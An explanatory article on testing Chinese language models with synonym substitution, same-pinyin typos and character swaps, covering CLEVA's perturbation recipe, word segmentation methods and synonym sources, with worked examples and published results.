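# Testing Chinese language models with synonym substitution, same-pinyin typos and character swaps

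## Chinese text, robustness tests and the three perturbations

In a robustness test, an evaluator takes a question with a known answer, rewords it in a way that should not change the answer, and gives the altered question to a language model. The model loses credit if it answers the original correctly but the altered version incorrectly. A rule-based alteration of this kind is called a perturbation, and the unaltered question is called the clean text. Evaluators often apply several perturbations together, each at a stated rate, and this fixed combination is called a recipe. One recipe for Chinese, published in 2023 as part of the CLEVA platform for evaluating Chinese language models, combines three perturbations: replacing words with synonyms, replacing words with others that have the same pronunciation, and swapping characters.

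Such tests exist because benchmark questions are tidier than what people type. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how untidy English text affects accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from Alibaba, solved 84.5 percent of the unaltered problems. It solved 70.6 percent when one word in ten had a letter replaced by one from a neighbouring key, and 56.9 percent when one word in ten had two letters transposed. Adding "um" and "you know" made almost no difference. Stronger models also lose accuracy. With extended reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 90.5 to 75.8 percent under keyboard slips, averaged over four benchmarks, though with only 100 questions from each.

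Perturbing text to test robustness works only if the correct answer stays the same. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the paper behind Stanford's HELM framework, therefore uses only natural and fairly mild perturbations. It applies them only to text classification, question answering and information retrieval, because for long free-form text it is hard to say how the reference answer should change. HELM also contains tests in which the correct answer does change. Stanford CRFM's *Perturbations*, a documentation page from the centre that maintains HELM, gives an example about a film series. The original question is whether a certain film is the last (no), and the altered question is whether it is the first of several (yes). A model that repeats its old answer fails. If a supposedly harmless perturbation accidentally changes the correct answer, a model that reads carefully and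 answers the new question is wrongly penalised.

### Random perturbation and adversarial search

The simplest way to perturb a text is to choose words at random. The evaluator sets a rate, and a program picks the words to alter. The model under test does not affect which words are picked, so every model can receive the same altered text. Each altered item requires one query.

An adversarial search tries a change to the text, checks whether it moves the model towards a wrong answer, keeps it if it does, and repeats until the model fails or the search reaches its limit. TextFooler, a well-known method of this type, looks for the words that matter most to a model's output and replaces them with near-synonyms. A successful search proves that a damaging rewording exists, but doesn't measure how often a user would stumble on one. A random test estimates that frequency, provided the random changes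 resemble what users do. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* leaves out adversarial search because it takes many queries for every item, each depending on the last.

*Calling the Bluff* (2026) compares both approaches on a detector of harmful chat dialogue, using 500 test samples. Replacing half of the content words with their pronunciation in Latin letters changed the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.0014. Substituting characters that sound or look alike raised it by 0.0110, but the paper does not claim this gain is real, because it has no error estimates. Random tests often produce differences this small, in either direction.

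CLEVA perturbs text at random. Its "worst-case accuracy" score uses the lowest result among the versions of each item already generated, without searching for harder ones.

### Characters, words and pinyin

Each Chinese character stands for one syllable and usually has its own meaning. More than 80,000 characters exist, but most are rare or are variants of others. *Phun-Bench* (Yue, Shen and Lu, 2026), a benchmark of how well models handle the sounds of Chinese, starts from the government's list of 8,105 standard characters. The list includes 3,500 characters in frequent use, 3,000 in less frequent use, and 1,605 that occur mainly in names and technical terms.

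A Chinese word can be one character or several, and writers leave no spaces between words. The sentence 我想买一部新手机, "I want to buy a new phone", an example from Stanford CRFM's documentation, has eight characters but seven words: 我 (I), 想 (want), 买 (buy), 一 (one), 部 (a counting word for machines), 新 (new) and 手机 (phone, from 手, "hand", and 机, "machine"). Readers see the boundaries because they know the language. A program that replaces whole words has to find them first, a step called word segmentation.

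Pinyin is the official system for spelling Mandarin in Latin letters. A syllable has an optional opening consonant, a vowel part that may end in a nasal, and a tone. In gāo (高, "tall"), these are g, ao and the first tone, which some writers mark with a number instead, as in gao1. Mandarin has four tones and an unstressed neutral tone. For example, mā (妈) means "mother", má (麻) "hemp", mǎ (马) "horse" and mà (骂) "scold". In toneless pinyin, all four are written ma.

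Mandarin has roughly 400 syllables without tone and about 1,300 with it. The 8,105 standard characters therefore average about twenty per toneless syllable and six per toned one, but the distribution is very uneven, and syllables such as shi, yi and ji have dozens. Characters or words that sound the same, tone included, are homophones. Requiring the same tone limits the available substitutes. Yue and colleagues tried to rewrite 2,857 common idioms by replacing each of the four characters with a homophone, and ended up with 1,098, though they used only characters with a single pronunciation. CLEVA's recipe ignores tone, which allows many more substitutes.

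Many characters also have more than one pronunciation, depending on the word. 行 is xíng when it means "walk" but háng in 银行, "bank". Yue and colleagues removed these polyphones from the official list, which shortened it by about a third, to 5,345 characters. A program that converts text to pinyin one character at a time will therefore make mistakes that a program that uses whole words can avoid.

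### From keyboard to character to token

Chinese has too many characters for each to have its own key, so most people in mainland China type pinyin without tones into an input method, software that lists candidate characters. Someone who types shouji may see 手机 (shǒujī, "phone"), 收集 (shōují, "collect"), 手迹 (shǒujì, "handwriting") and 首级 (shǒují, "severed head"). The software ranks the candidates by how common they are, and current versions also use the neighbouring words and the user's habits. The typist presses the space bar for the first candidate or a number for another.

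Typing Chinese with pinyin input produces a kind of error that is rare in English. An English typo usually produces a non-word, such as "expkains". A Chinese typist who picks the wrong candidate gets a real word with the same pinyin as the intended one but an unrelated meaning, so a spell checker that looks for non-words won't catch it.

Language models process text as tokens rather than characters. Tokens are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary, which a program builds by merging sequences that often occur together. A common Chinese word or character may be one token, but a rare character may take two or three, because the usual encoding stores it as three bytes and the vocabulary may lack an entry for the whole character. Token boundaries differ between models and may not match the word boundaries a segmenter would choose.

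Zhu and colleagues trace much of the damage from English typos to tokenization, which splits a misspelled word into odd fragments. Among questions that a model had answered correctly without typos, the degree of fragmentation predicted a wrong answer better than the other three signals they measured. A same-pinyin substitution in Chinese may cause no fragmentation. When 收集 replaces 手机, for example, it is also a common word, and the model may well receive it as a single familiar token. If the model then fails, the more likely reason is that it has read a different word.

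A human reader can often repair such an error by sounding it out. This is harder for a model because Chinese tokens, unlike English spelling, give little hint of sound. The models that Yue and colleagues tested, released in 2024 and 2025, had mostly learned the pronunciations anyway. GPT-4o gave the right pinyin for every frequent character in its sample, while three native-speaking students got 98 percent right. But the models did worse than the students, who were almost always right, at recovering a common idiom from a nonsense string of homophones.

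### Why English recipes do not carry over

HELM's standard recipe for perturbing English text contracts phrases ("She is" becomes "She's"), turns everything into lower case, replaces words with common misspellings at a rate of 0.1, and varies the number of spaces between words. It would leave 我想买一部新手机 unchanged, because the sentence has no phrase to contract, no capital letters, no entry in a list of English misspellings and no spaces. Every model would therefore look perfectly robust.

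Tools built on English spelling are still appearing. *perturber* (October 2026), a text-perturbation service, offers dropped apostrophes, contractions, changes of case, keyboard slips and synonyms from WordNet, an English dictionary database. A few of its options would work on Chinese, such as inserting invisible spaces between characters, but typists don't make these changes. According to *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), most research on altered input concerns English, so the effect of typos in other languages has remained unclear.

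One way round the problem is to apply an English rule to Chinese, as Zhu and colleagues did in an extra experiment on CMath, a set of Chinese elementary-school mathematics problems. They replaced characters with their neighbours in Unicode, the international table of character codes, instead of using neighbouring keys. This lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, from 94 to 64 percent on 100 problems, while swapping adjacent characters lowered it to 81 percent. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the mechanism they found in English is not specific to Latin script.

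The drop is large, but it is hard to connect with anything people type. Unicode arranges most Chinese characters by their written components, so the neighbours of 机 are 朹 and 朻, which share its left half but which few readers would recognise. Nobody typing in pinyin would produce them by accident. Worse, in a mathematics test, replacing 三 ("three") with its neighbour 上 ("up") can remove a quantity that the problem depends on. Perturbations for Chinese need to be designed around its own words, sounds and input methods.

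### The CLEVA recipe and its origins

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) combine three random perturbations in *CLEVA*. Synonym substitution replaces words with a probability of 0.3. Same-pinyin substitution, which they call the "butter finger" perturbation, replaces words with others that have the same pinyin, ignoring tone, with a probability of 0.05. Character swapping exchanges any two characters, also with a probability of 0.05. They segment the text into words with LTP, a Chinese language-processing toolkit.

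The name "butter fingers" comes from *NL-Augmenter* (Dhole, Gangal and colleagues, 2021), a library of 117 text transformations contributed by researchers in return for co-authorship. The English transformation imitates clumsy typing by replacing letters with their neighbours on the keyboard, so that "coffee" becomes "coffwe". A Chinese version with the same name replaces words and characters with others that have similar pinyin, following the default pinyin keyboards of Windows and Mac OS. The library also has a transformation that replaces Chinese words with synonyms or antonyms from dictionaries, and one that swaps two adjacent characters. CLEVA's swap doesn't require the characters to be adjacent.

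HELM followed in 2022 and drew heavily on NL-Augmenter for its English perturbations. Li and colleagues took their scoring from HELM and modelled their perturbations on NL-Augmenter. On 2 November 2023, CUHK LaVi Lab announced in the project's code repository, *CLEVA*, that HELM now included the platform, with a setting named cleva_robustness for the Chinese robustness test. Stanford CRFM's description of the Chinese mix in HELM differs slightly from CLEVA's. It lists synonym substitution at 0.3 and same-pinyin substitution at 0.05, but no character swap.

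Each perturbation can be tried separately on the sentence about the phone. The same-pinyin version below is Stanford CRFM's own example.

| Version | Text | Pinyin | Gloss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 我想买一部新手机 | wǒ xiǎng mǎi yī bù xīn shǒujī | I want to buy a new phone |
| Synonym substitution | 我想购买一部新手机 | wǒ xiǎng gòumǎi yī bù xīn shǒujī | I want to purchase a new phone |
| Same-pinyin substitution | 我想买一部新收集 | wǒ xiǎng mǎi yī bù xīn shōují | I want to buy a new "collect" |
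| Character swap | 我买想一部新手机 | wǒ mǎi xiǎng yī bù xīn shǒujī | I "buy want" a new phone |

The sentence with 购买 is normal Chinese, slightly more formal than the original. The version with 收集 is wrong in writing, but read aloud it differs from the original only in tone, and "buy" and the counting word for machines make it clear that "phone" was meant. The swap in the last row happens to fall on two neighbouring one-character words, so it changes the word order but leaves each word intact. An English letter swap changes the spelling within a word, and "porblem" still looks like "problem". The smallest unit a program can swap in Chinese text is a character, and six of the eight characters in this sentence are words by themselves.

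## Dividing Chinese text into words

CLEVA's synonym and same-pinyin perturbations both depend on word segmentation. The segmentation program has to infer where words begin and end, and some of its results will be wrong or open to dispute.

### What counts as a word

*DuQM* (2021), a set of Chinese questions with altered wording, uses the usual definition of a word, the smallest unit of speech that has a meaning and can stand on its own. The definition works for 手机 ("phone"), since neither 手 ("hand") nor 机 ("machine") means "phone". It works less well for 部 in 我想买一部新手机 ("I want to buy a new phone"), where 部 is a counting word and needs a number in front of it. One could treat 一部 as a single word, which gives the sentence six words instead of seven.

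Names can also be hard to divide. Fang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Word Segmentation, Part-of-Speech Tagging, and Named Entity Recognition*, divided 208 passages from Chinese periodicals of 1900 to 1950 into words by hand. They found that 上海图书馆 ("Shanghai Library") could reasonably be one word or two. 教授 is one word in modern Chinese, "professor", but two in classical Chinese, where it means "to impart knowledge". Two members of the team checked each passage and discussed any differences. The team did not publish how often the two disagreed, but concluded that a Chinese text often has no single correct division.

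Each organisation that builds a segmented corpus, a collection of text that people have divided into words by hand, writes its own standard for such cases. Four corpora from a 2005 contest are still used as tests. They come from Academia Sinica in Taiwan, City University of Hong Kong, Microsoft Research and Peking University. In the review *Research on Core Issues and Mainstream Algorithms of Chinese Word Segmentation*, Ren (2026) lists the lack of a common standard among the field's long-standing problems, along with ambiguous strings and words missing from the dictionary.

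Differences between standards also affect F1, the usual measure of accuracy. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the program's words that match the hand-made division, and recall, the share of the hand-made words that the program found. Suppose the hand-made division of the sentence about the phone has seven words. A program that misreads the sentence and outputs 新手 ("novice") and 机 ("machine") in place of 新 ("new") and 手机 ("phone") gets five of seven right, an F1 of 71 percent. A program that only joins 一部 into one word, a defensible difference of convention, gets five of its six words right and finds five of the seven, so its F1 is only slightly higher, at 77 percent.

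### How jieba divides a sentence

jieba, a widely used free tool whose name is Chinese for "to stutter", combines a dictionary with word frequencies. It begins by looking up every string of neighbouring characters in its dictionary and recording all the words it finds. In 新手机 these are 新, 手, 机, 新手 and 手机. The result is a graph in which each path from the start of the sentence to the end is a possible division.

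The program then picks the most probable path. It estimates each word's probability by dividing the word's dictionary count by the total count of all words, then multiplies these probabilities along the path. The comparison of the three divisions below uses made-up counts of 2,000 for 新, 1,000 for 手, 500 for 手机, 200 for 机 and 50 for 新手, out of a total of one million.

| Division | Calculation | Probability |
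|---|---|---|
| 新 + 手机 ("new phone") | 0.002 × 0.0005 | 1 in a million |
| 新手 + 机 ("novice machine") | 0.00005 × 0.0002 | 1 in 100 million |
| 新 + 手 + 机 ("new hand machine") | 0.002 × 0.001 × 0.0002 | 4 in 10 billion |

The correct division scores highest by a wide margin. The last one scores low because each extra word multiplies the result by another small fraction, so the method favours fewer, longer words. Even an eight-character sentence has 128 possible divisions. To avoid comparing them all, jieba uses dynamic programming, working through the sentence and keeping only the best division up to each point.

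For words that aren't in its dictionary, jieba falls back on a hidden Markov model, which labels each character as the beginning, middle or end of a word, or as a word by itself. It bases the labels on statistics about where each character tends to occur in words and which label tends to follow which.

This method can divide text wrongly because it scores each word separately and ignores the words around it. For example, 新手机会很贵 ("the new phone will be expensive") and 新手机会很少 ("novices have few opportunities") begin with the same four characters, but these divide as 新 + 手机 + 会 ("will") in the first sentence and 新手 + 机会 ("opportunity") in the second. No dictionary word includes both the fourth and fifth characters, so jieba's calculation divides the first four the same way both times, and one of the two divisions must be wrong. *Segment First or Comprehend First?* (Zhang, He and colleagues,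 2025) gives 武汉市长 ("mayor of Wuhan") as another string that this method can get wrong, since 武汉市 ("Wuhan City") and 长 ("long") are both frequent words.

Overlaps of this kind are fairly common. *Compound interpretation is based on analogy* (2026) used a dictionary to divide three-character words into a two-character word and a remaining character. In 15.1 percent of the words that could be divided this way, the first two characters and the last two both formed words, as in 新手机. The figure comes from a word list, so it doesn't show how often overlaps occur in running text. Other ambiguities involve no overlap. 马上 usually means "immediately", but in 从马上下来 ("get down from the horse") it is two words, "horse" and "on". A program that treats 马上 as one word here and replaces it with 立刻 (also "immediately") produces "get down from immediately".

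### How a neural segmenter divides a sentence

LTP, the toolkit CLEVA uses, is a neural segmenter. According to Ren, segmenters of this type work by labelling characters. The network converts each character to a list of numbers and adjusts the list based on the characters on both sides. A final layer assigns each character a probability for each label, typically B for the beginning of a word, M for the middle, E for the end and S for a single-character word. Some systems add a step that rules out impossible sequences, such as a B followed by an S. The program cuts the text after every E and S.

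For 我想买一部新手机, the correct labels are S S S S S S B E, while the labels for the "novice" division would be S S S S S B E S. Because the labels depend on the whole sentence, the network can use 买 ("buy") and 部 as evidence that the speaker means a phone. It can also give 新手机会 different labels before 贵 ("expensive") and before 少 ("few"), which jieba can't do with its word counts.

A neural segmenter learns its standard for dividing words from hand-divided text. If the training corpus treats 一部 as one word, the segmenter will too. Changing the segmenter in a robustness test can therefore change which words are available for replacement, even if both segmenters divide every sentence correctly by their own standards. Stanford CRFM's documentation for the Chinese perturbations in HELM does not name a segmenter, so the documentation alone is not enough to reproduce the same divisions.

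### Accuracy and speed

Fang and colleagues used their 208 passages to compare jieba with several language models. They gave the models one worked example and asked them to segment the text and identify parts of speech and names. The F1 scores below are for segmentation alone, but the times cover all three tasks.

| Program | All passages | Prose after 1920 | Prose before 1920 | Poetry | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
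| jieba | 81.7 | 88.4 | 76.3 | 70.7 | 8 seconds |
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 94.7 | 85.7 | 93.1 | 13 minutes |
| o3-mini | 94.5 | 95.7 | 91.5 | 95.4 | 88 minutes |

jieba does much worse on older prose and on poetry, which differ most from the modern text behind its dictionary. The language models vary less. All of them date from 2024 or early 2025, so current models may well do better. But since the passages often have several valid divisions, a score of 100 would partly mean agreeing with Fang and colleagues on matters of taste.

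Language models scored lower when Zhang and colleagues gave them only a simple instruction to insert spaces between words. On the Microsoft Research corpus, GPT-4 scored 75.0 and the much smaller Qwen1.5-7B, from Alibaba, scored 84.2. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model may understand a sentence and still lose points because its division doesn't follow the corpus's standard. Smaller models also made errors that a conventional segmenter can't make, such as repeating, replacing or translating words. In a robustness test, these errors would alter the text before any perturbation. An evaluator who segments text with a language model should therefore remove the spaces from its output and check that the result matches the original sentence.

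Language models are also slow at segmentation. Qwen1.5-14B took 3.65 hours to divide the Microsoft Research test set. Zhang and colleagues then built a word list from the model's output and used it in a fast statistical segmenter, which finished in two seconds and scored slightly higher (87.7 against 85.9). jieba is about as fast, with a documented speed of 400 kilobytes, or roughly 130,000 characters, per second on an old desktop processor. A slow method could still be practical for random perturbation, which requires an evaluator to segment each item only once. But at GPT-4o's pace in the test by Fang and colleagues, segmenting CLEVA's 370,000 items one at a time would take about 16 days, even if they were as short as the passages in that test.

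Specialised and informal texts are harder to segment because they contain many words that are missing from dictionaries and training data. Ren's examples are names, technical terms, abbreviations and new internet words. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of unfamiliar vocabulary by building the word list for their fast segmenter from one corpus and testing it on another. On the Peking University corpus, the segmenter scored 87.7 with a list built from that corpus and 75.2 with one built from the Microsoft Research corpus. Both corpora consist of edited text, so the loss could be larger on chat messages or medical notes. Users can add their own dictionary to jieba, which helps with technical terms but less with slang, because slang changes quickly.

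### TextFlint's test of segmenters

Segmenters can also fail when someone rewrites a sentence slightly. Gui, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested eight segmentation models with *TextFlint*, their toolkit for robustness tests in English and Chinese. They applied five transformations to CTB6, a corpus divided into words by hand, and compared F1 scores before and after. The scores below are averages over the eight models.

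| Transformation | What it does | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwapName | Picks a name whose first character forms a word with the character before it | 91.5 | 88.4 |
| SwapNum | Replaces numbers, often creating long expressions | 91.8 | 86.9 |
| SwapVerb | Repeats a verb, as in 看 → 看一看 ("look" → "have a look") | 89.8 | 85.6 |
| SwapContraction | Expands short forms, as in 中国 → 中华人民共和国 ("China" → "People's Republic of China") | 92.3 | 86.4 |
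| SwapSyn | Replaces words with synonyms | 91.7 | 89.3 |

SwapName creates the same kind of overlap as 新手机. In 我朝小明挥了挥手 ("I waved at Xiao Ming"), it changes the name to 向明 (Xiang Ming). The characters 朝 ("at") and 向 can then be read as 朝向 ("towards"), and a segmenter that treats them as one word splits the name.

Two of the eight models use a much older method, maximum matching, which takes the longest dictionary word at each point. Working forwards through 新手机, it wrongly takes 新手 and leaves 机, but working backwards it correctly takes 手机 and leaves 新. These two models scored between 82 and 85 on the original sentences, whereas most of the five neural models scored about 95. The neural models also lost accuracy. The one with the highest score on the sentences for SwapContraction fell from 96.5 to 89.5.

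Some of these losses may reflect different segmentation standards rather than errors, because corpora could reasonably differ on whether 看一看 or the full name of China is one word. The eight models are also old, and Gui and colleagues didn't test LTP. The SwapSyn result still matters for any method that perturbs text in stages, because synonym substitution alone made the next segmentation less accurate.

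### From a wrong division to a nonsensical sentence

A segmentation error affects the test only when the program replaces one of the wrongly divided words. Suppose a segmenter divides 我想买一部新手机 ("I want to buy a new phone") as 我 / 想 / 买 / 一 / 部 / 新手 / 机, and the synonym perturbation selects 新手 ("novice"). A synonym dictionary might offer 菜鸟, a slang word for a beginner. The output is then 我想买一部菜鸟机, "I want to buy a rookie machine". 菜鸟 is a correct synonym for 新手, but the sentence no longer mentions a phone. If the dictionary offers 生手 instead, the output is 我想买一部生手机, which a reader will probably divide as 生 + 手机, "a raw phone".

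If the question is what the speaker wants to buy, the reference answer is still "a phone", so a model that correctly answers "a rookie machine" is marked wrong.

Two correct divisions of the same text can also lead to different substitutions, because a program can replace only the words the segmenter outputs. TextFlint's synonym code, for example, looks up each segmented word in a synonym list and records the positions of those it finds. If the segmenter divides 上海图书馆 ("Shanghai Library") into 上海 and 图书馆, the program can look for a synonym of 图书馆 ("library"). If the segmenter outputs the name as one word, the list needs an entry for the full name, which is unlikely.

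The division also determines the number of random draws. Suppose each word has its own 0.3 chance of replacement, as CLEVA's description of its synonym perturbation suggests, and every word has a synonym. With the seven-word division, an average of 2.1 words are replaced, and the sentence stays unchanged 8 percent of the time. Treating 一部 as one word lowers the average to 1.8 and raises the chance of no change to 12 percent. The expected number of characters inside replaced words is 2.4 either way, because every character belongs to exactly one word, so longer words concentrate the same expected amount of change in fewer places.

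### Characters and sentence-pieces as alternatives

Replacing single characters avoids segmentation, but it can split words. For example, a program might replace 手 ("hand") in 手机 ("mobile phone") with 掌 ("palm"), producing 掌机, a handheld games console. To avoid this, *Expanding Scope* (2023), which adapts English adversarial attacks to Chinese, first divides the text into words with jieba. HELM's same-pinyin perturbation can work on either words or characters, and it uses words by default.

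A third option is to have a program learn units from raw text. Li, Shao and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples in Chinese Texts Using Sentence-Pieces*, built a vocabulary of 60,000 pieces from frequent character sequences, without first segmenting the text into words. Only 9 percent of the pieces are single characters. Most have two or three characters, and some are whole phrases, such as 这个问题 ("this problem"). They trained a language model on these pieces to suggest replacements. For 今天 ("today"), it suggests the synonym 今日, the shorter 今 and the longer 今天的 ("today's").

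Researchers compared replacement by piece, by character and by jieba-segmented word in an adversarial search against BERT, an older language model they had trained to classify Chinese texts. They used 200 examples from each of four datasets. Human judges then checked whether the original category still fitted each altered text and rated its fluency from 1 to 5. The results for Weibo, a set of social media posts sorted by emotion, are typical.

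| Unit replaced | BERT's accuracy after the search (92.0 before) | Category still fits | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | 27.0 | 88% | 4.0 |
| Word | 30.0 | 89% | 4.0 |
| Piece | 35.0 | 90% | 4.2 |

The version that replaced pieces received the best ratings on all four datasets and lowered BERT's accuracy slightly less. The differences are small, and the quality of the substitutes may explain part of them, since the character version took its substitutes from the standard Chinese BERT and the word version took them from a table of similar words.

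Even when the replaced unit looks natural, the meaning can change. One altered court report changes 打伤 ("beat and injured") to 重伤 ("seriously injured"), and BERT's classification switches from intentional injury to drunk driving. The switch is a failure because intentional injury is still the right category. But the next sentence still describes the injury as minor, so a question about its severity would now have two conflicting answers.

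## Replacing words with synonyms

In 我想买一部新手机 ("I want to buy a new phone"), 买 ("buy") can safely become 购买 ("purchase"). Replacing 想 is riskier because it means "want" here but can also mean "think" or "miss". A program that picks 想念 ("miss") produces "I miss buy a new phone". Whether synonym substitution produces fair questions depends largely on where the program finds its synonyms and whether it checks them against the sentence.

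### Strict and loose synonymy

Two words are synonyms in the strict sense if one can replace the other in a given sentence without changing its meaning, and in the loose sense if a thesaurus lists them together. An example in TextFlint's code meets the strict standard, changing 先生过奖了 ("You flatter me, sir") to 先生过誉了, which means the same. Stanford CRFM's English example meets only the loose standard. It changes "This was a good movie, would watch again" to "This was a dependable movie, would determine again". WordNet groups "dependable" with "good" because of phrases such as "a good investment", but people don't describe films as dependable.

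Random recipes use the loose sense. In NL-Augmenter, Dhole and colleagues gave up strict equivalence for "quasi-paraphrases", sentences that mean roughly the same. They had little choice, because automatic strict paraphrasing "barely exists", according to *Random Text Perturbations Work, but not Always* (2022). That paper is about creating extra training data, where a few bad sentences among thousands do little harm, but in a robustness test every bad sentence can lower a model's score.

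People also find strict synonymy hard to judge. *Chinese Lexical Substitution* (Qiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset of 33,695 cases, each consisting of a word in a sentence from a newspaper, a novel or Wikipedia and a list of possible substitutes. Four programs proposed substitutes, and three native speakers per case judged them and could add their own. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.594 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Qiang and colleagues call this substantial, although it falls in the "moderate" band of the scale they cite. They kept every substitute that at least one annotator had approved, so the list for 形式 ("form"), in a sentence about a chemical that usually exists "in the form of a hydrate", includes 姿态 ("posture").

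### Where the candidates come from

The simplest source of synonyms is a thesaurus. Tongyici Cilin ("Forest of Synonyms"), first published in 1983, arranges Chinese words in a hierarchy, from broad classes such as people and objects down to small groups of words with similar meanings. Harbin Institute of Technology later extended it to about 77,000 entries. A program finds the target word's group and takes the other members as candidates. Each group has a mark that distinguishes synonyms from words that only belong to the same category, and a program that ignores the mark will mix the two. OpenAttack's *AttackAssist*, a list of data files for a toolkit that runs adversarial searches, lists the Cilin dictionary at 1.4 megabytes and a set of Chinese word vectors at 3 gigabytes.

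HowNet, a database by Dong Zhendong and Dong Qiang, breaks each sense of a word into sememes, basic units of meaning such as "human", "male" and "young". About 2,000 sememes cover more than 100,000 words. A program can treat two words as interchangeable if they share a sense with the same sememes. This finds pairs that a thesaurus lacks, but the definitions are coarse. 苹果 ("apple") and 梨 ("pear") can both be defined by the single sememe "fruit", so the program may swap one for the other. TextAttack, another toolkit for adversarial searches, includes HowNet substitution for Chinese.

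A word vector is a list of numbers that a program computes from the words that appear near a given word in a large corpus. Words used in similar contexts get similar vectors, and the words with the nearest vectors become the candidate substitutes. These words can have different meanings, as "hot" and "cold" do. When Qiang and colleagues looked for substitutes for 包含 ("contain") in a sentence about a meteorite, the words with the nearest vectors included 程序包 ("software package"). For 用作 ("serve as") in a sentence about a laxative, they included 媒染剂 ("mordant", a chemical that fixes dye).

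Thesauruses, HowNet and ordinary word vectors give the same candidates for a word wherever it occurs, while a masked language model such as BERT bases them on the sentence. The program hides the target word, and the model, which was trained to fill gaps in ordinary text, assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary. The most probable entries become the candidates. They usually fit the grammar, but the method doesn't ensure that they mean the same as the hidden word. For example, one sentence in the dataset is about a singer who became famous (成名) with the song "Clown". BERT's candidates include 出名 ("became well known"), which keeps the meaning, and 取名 ("took a name"), which reads fluently but makes the sentence false.

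Qiang and colleagues compared three of these sources, leaving out HowNet, and added a paraphrasing model they had trained on 5.2 million sentence pairs. They then put each candidate into the sentence and ranked the candidates by how close the new sentence stayed to the original, as measured by two language models. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the top candidate was on the approved list.

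| Source of candidates | Wikipedia | News | Novels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thesaurus (Cilin) | 51.2 | 65.9 | 54.5 |
| Word vectors | 41.1 | 55.8 | 46.1 |
| BERT | 50.0 | 80.9 | 54.2 |
| Paraphrasing model | 48.5 | 79.5 | 53.4 |
| All four combined | 57.0 | 84.9 | 64.3 |
| ChatGPT | 44.5 | 62.0 | 45.5 |
| ChatGLM | 35.4 | 48.1 | 38.1 |

On Wikipedia sentences, ranking the candidates raised a score for the first ten from 37.1 to 53.9 for BERT and from 18.5 to 46.4 for word vectors. The published descriptions of the Chinese synonym perturbation in NL-Augmenter and HELM do not mention ranking. In four examples that Qiang and colleagues work through, only 13 of the thesaurus's 39 leading candidates are on the approved lists, so a random pick from the 39 would be unapproved two times in three.

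The low scores of ChatGPT and ChatGLM, a Chinese chat model, are weak evidence about current language models, because both versions date from 2023 or earlier. The dataset also favours the four programs, since annotators mainly judged candidates that those programs had proposed. If ChatGPT suggested a good word that none of them had proposed, it counted as wrong unless an annotator had added it. This bias may be small, because when three other people came up with 742 substitutes from memory for a sample of the cases, all but 19 were already in the dataset.

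### The procedure in NL-Augmenter and HELM

Dhole and colleagues name two sources of synonyms for their Chinese transformation: a Chinese dictionary that the user guotong1988 published on GitHub, and the dictionary in nlpcda, a package for generating Chinese training data. HELM's documentation doesn't name a dictionary but refers to NL-Augmenter for details, so HELM presumably uses one or both of these dictionaries. The procedure works as follows on the sentence about the phone, with CLEVA's rate of 0.3.

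1. Segment the sentence into 我 / 想 / 买 / 一 / 部 / 新 / 手机.
2. Set aside punctuation and stopwords, which are very common words, such as 的, that carry little meaning by themselves.
3. For each remaining word, draw a random number between 0 and 1, and select the word if the number is below 0.3. Suppose this selects 买 ("buy") and 手机 ("phone").
4. Look up each selected word and pick one of its synonyms at random, such as 购买 ("purchase") and 移动电话 ("mobile telephone"). Leave a word unchanged if it has no entry.
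5. Join the words again, which gives 我想购买一部新移动电话.

The rate of 0.3 is therefore an upper limit. If the dictionary covers 60 percent of the eligible words, the program replaces 18 percent of them on average. The number of replacements also depends on the stopword list. TextAttack's Chinese list contains 我 ("I") and 一 ("one"), which leaves five eligible words in this sentence. Even if all five have synonyms, the average number of replacements falls from 2.1 to 1.5, and the chance that nothing changes rises from 8 to 17 percent. The list also protects the numerals from one to nine but not 十 ("ten") or 两 (the form of "two" used before counting words), which could matter in a mathematics problem.

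HELM's function also has a setting called trial_num, which defaults to 10. Stanford CRFM's documentation does not explain it, but the name suggests that it limits how many times the program tries to change a sentence before leaving it as it is. If so, the program replaces a larger share of the words in short questions than the stated rate. In a three-word question where every word has a synonym, a single attempt replaces 0.9 words on average and leaves the question unchanged 34 percent of the time. With up to ten attempts, almost every such question changes, and the average rises to 1.4 words, or 46 percent of the words.

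### The six replacements in HELM's example

Stanford CRFM illustrates the Chinese perturbation with a definition of 裸婚 ("naked marriage"), which means marrying without material wealth, for example with no home, car or savings. People sometimes use the term to stress how little choice they have, and sometimes to stress how much they care about feelings. The program made six replacements in the definition.

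| Replacement | Meaning | Effect in this passage |
|---|---|---|
| 的 → 底 | possessive particle → "bottom", formerly also a possessive particle | Wrong in modern Chinese, though some writers of the 1920s and 1930s used 底 this way |
| 例如 → 譬如说 | "for example" → "for instance" | Correct and slightly more conversational |
| 存款 → 储蓄 | "money in the bank" → "savings" | Correct, though 无存款 is the more usual phrase |
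| 也 → 亦 | "also" → "also" (literary) | Same meaning, but it clashes with the conversational 有时候 ("sometimes") next to it |
| 用于 → 用来 | "used for" → "used to" | Correct and perhaps better than the original, because a verb follows |
| 人 → 人士 | "people" → "persons of a certain kind" | Unnatural, because 人士 needs a description in front of it, as in 专业人士 ("professionals") |

Three replacements are fine, 亦 is stiff, and 底 and 人士 are mistakes. 人 and 人士 are synonyms only in the loose sense that the extended Cilin puts them in the same group. Even the good replacements wouldn't work in every sentence. 用来 works here because "stress" is a verb, but it would be ungrammatical in 用于食品 ("used in food"). None of the six replacements changes the definition of a naked marriage, so a question about the definition would have the same answer, though a fluent reader would notice that something was wrong with the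 text.

The program evidently makes a separate random draw for each occurrence of a word, because it changed one of the four 的 and one of the two 用于. It replaced six of about 34 words, or 18 percent. Either missing dictionary entries or chance could explain why this is below 30 percent.

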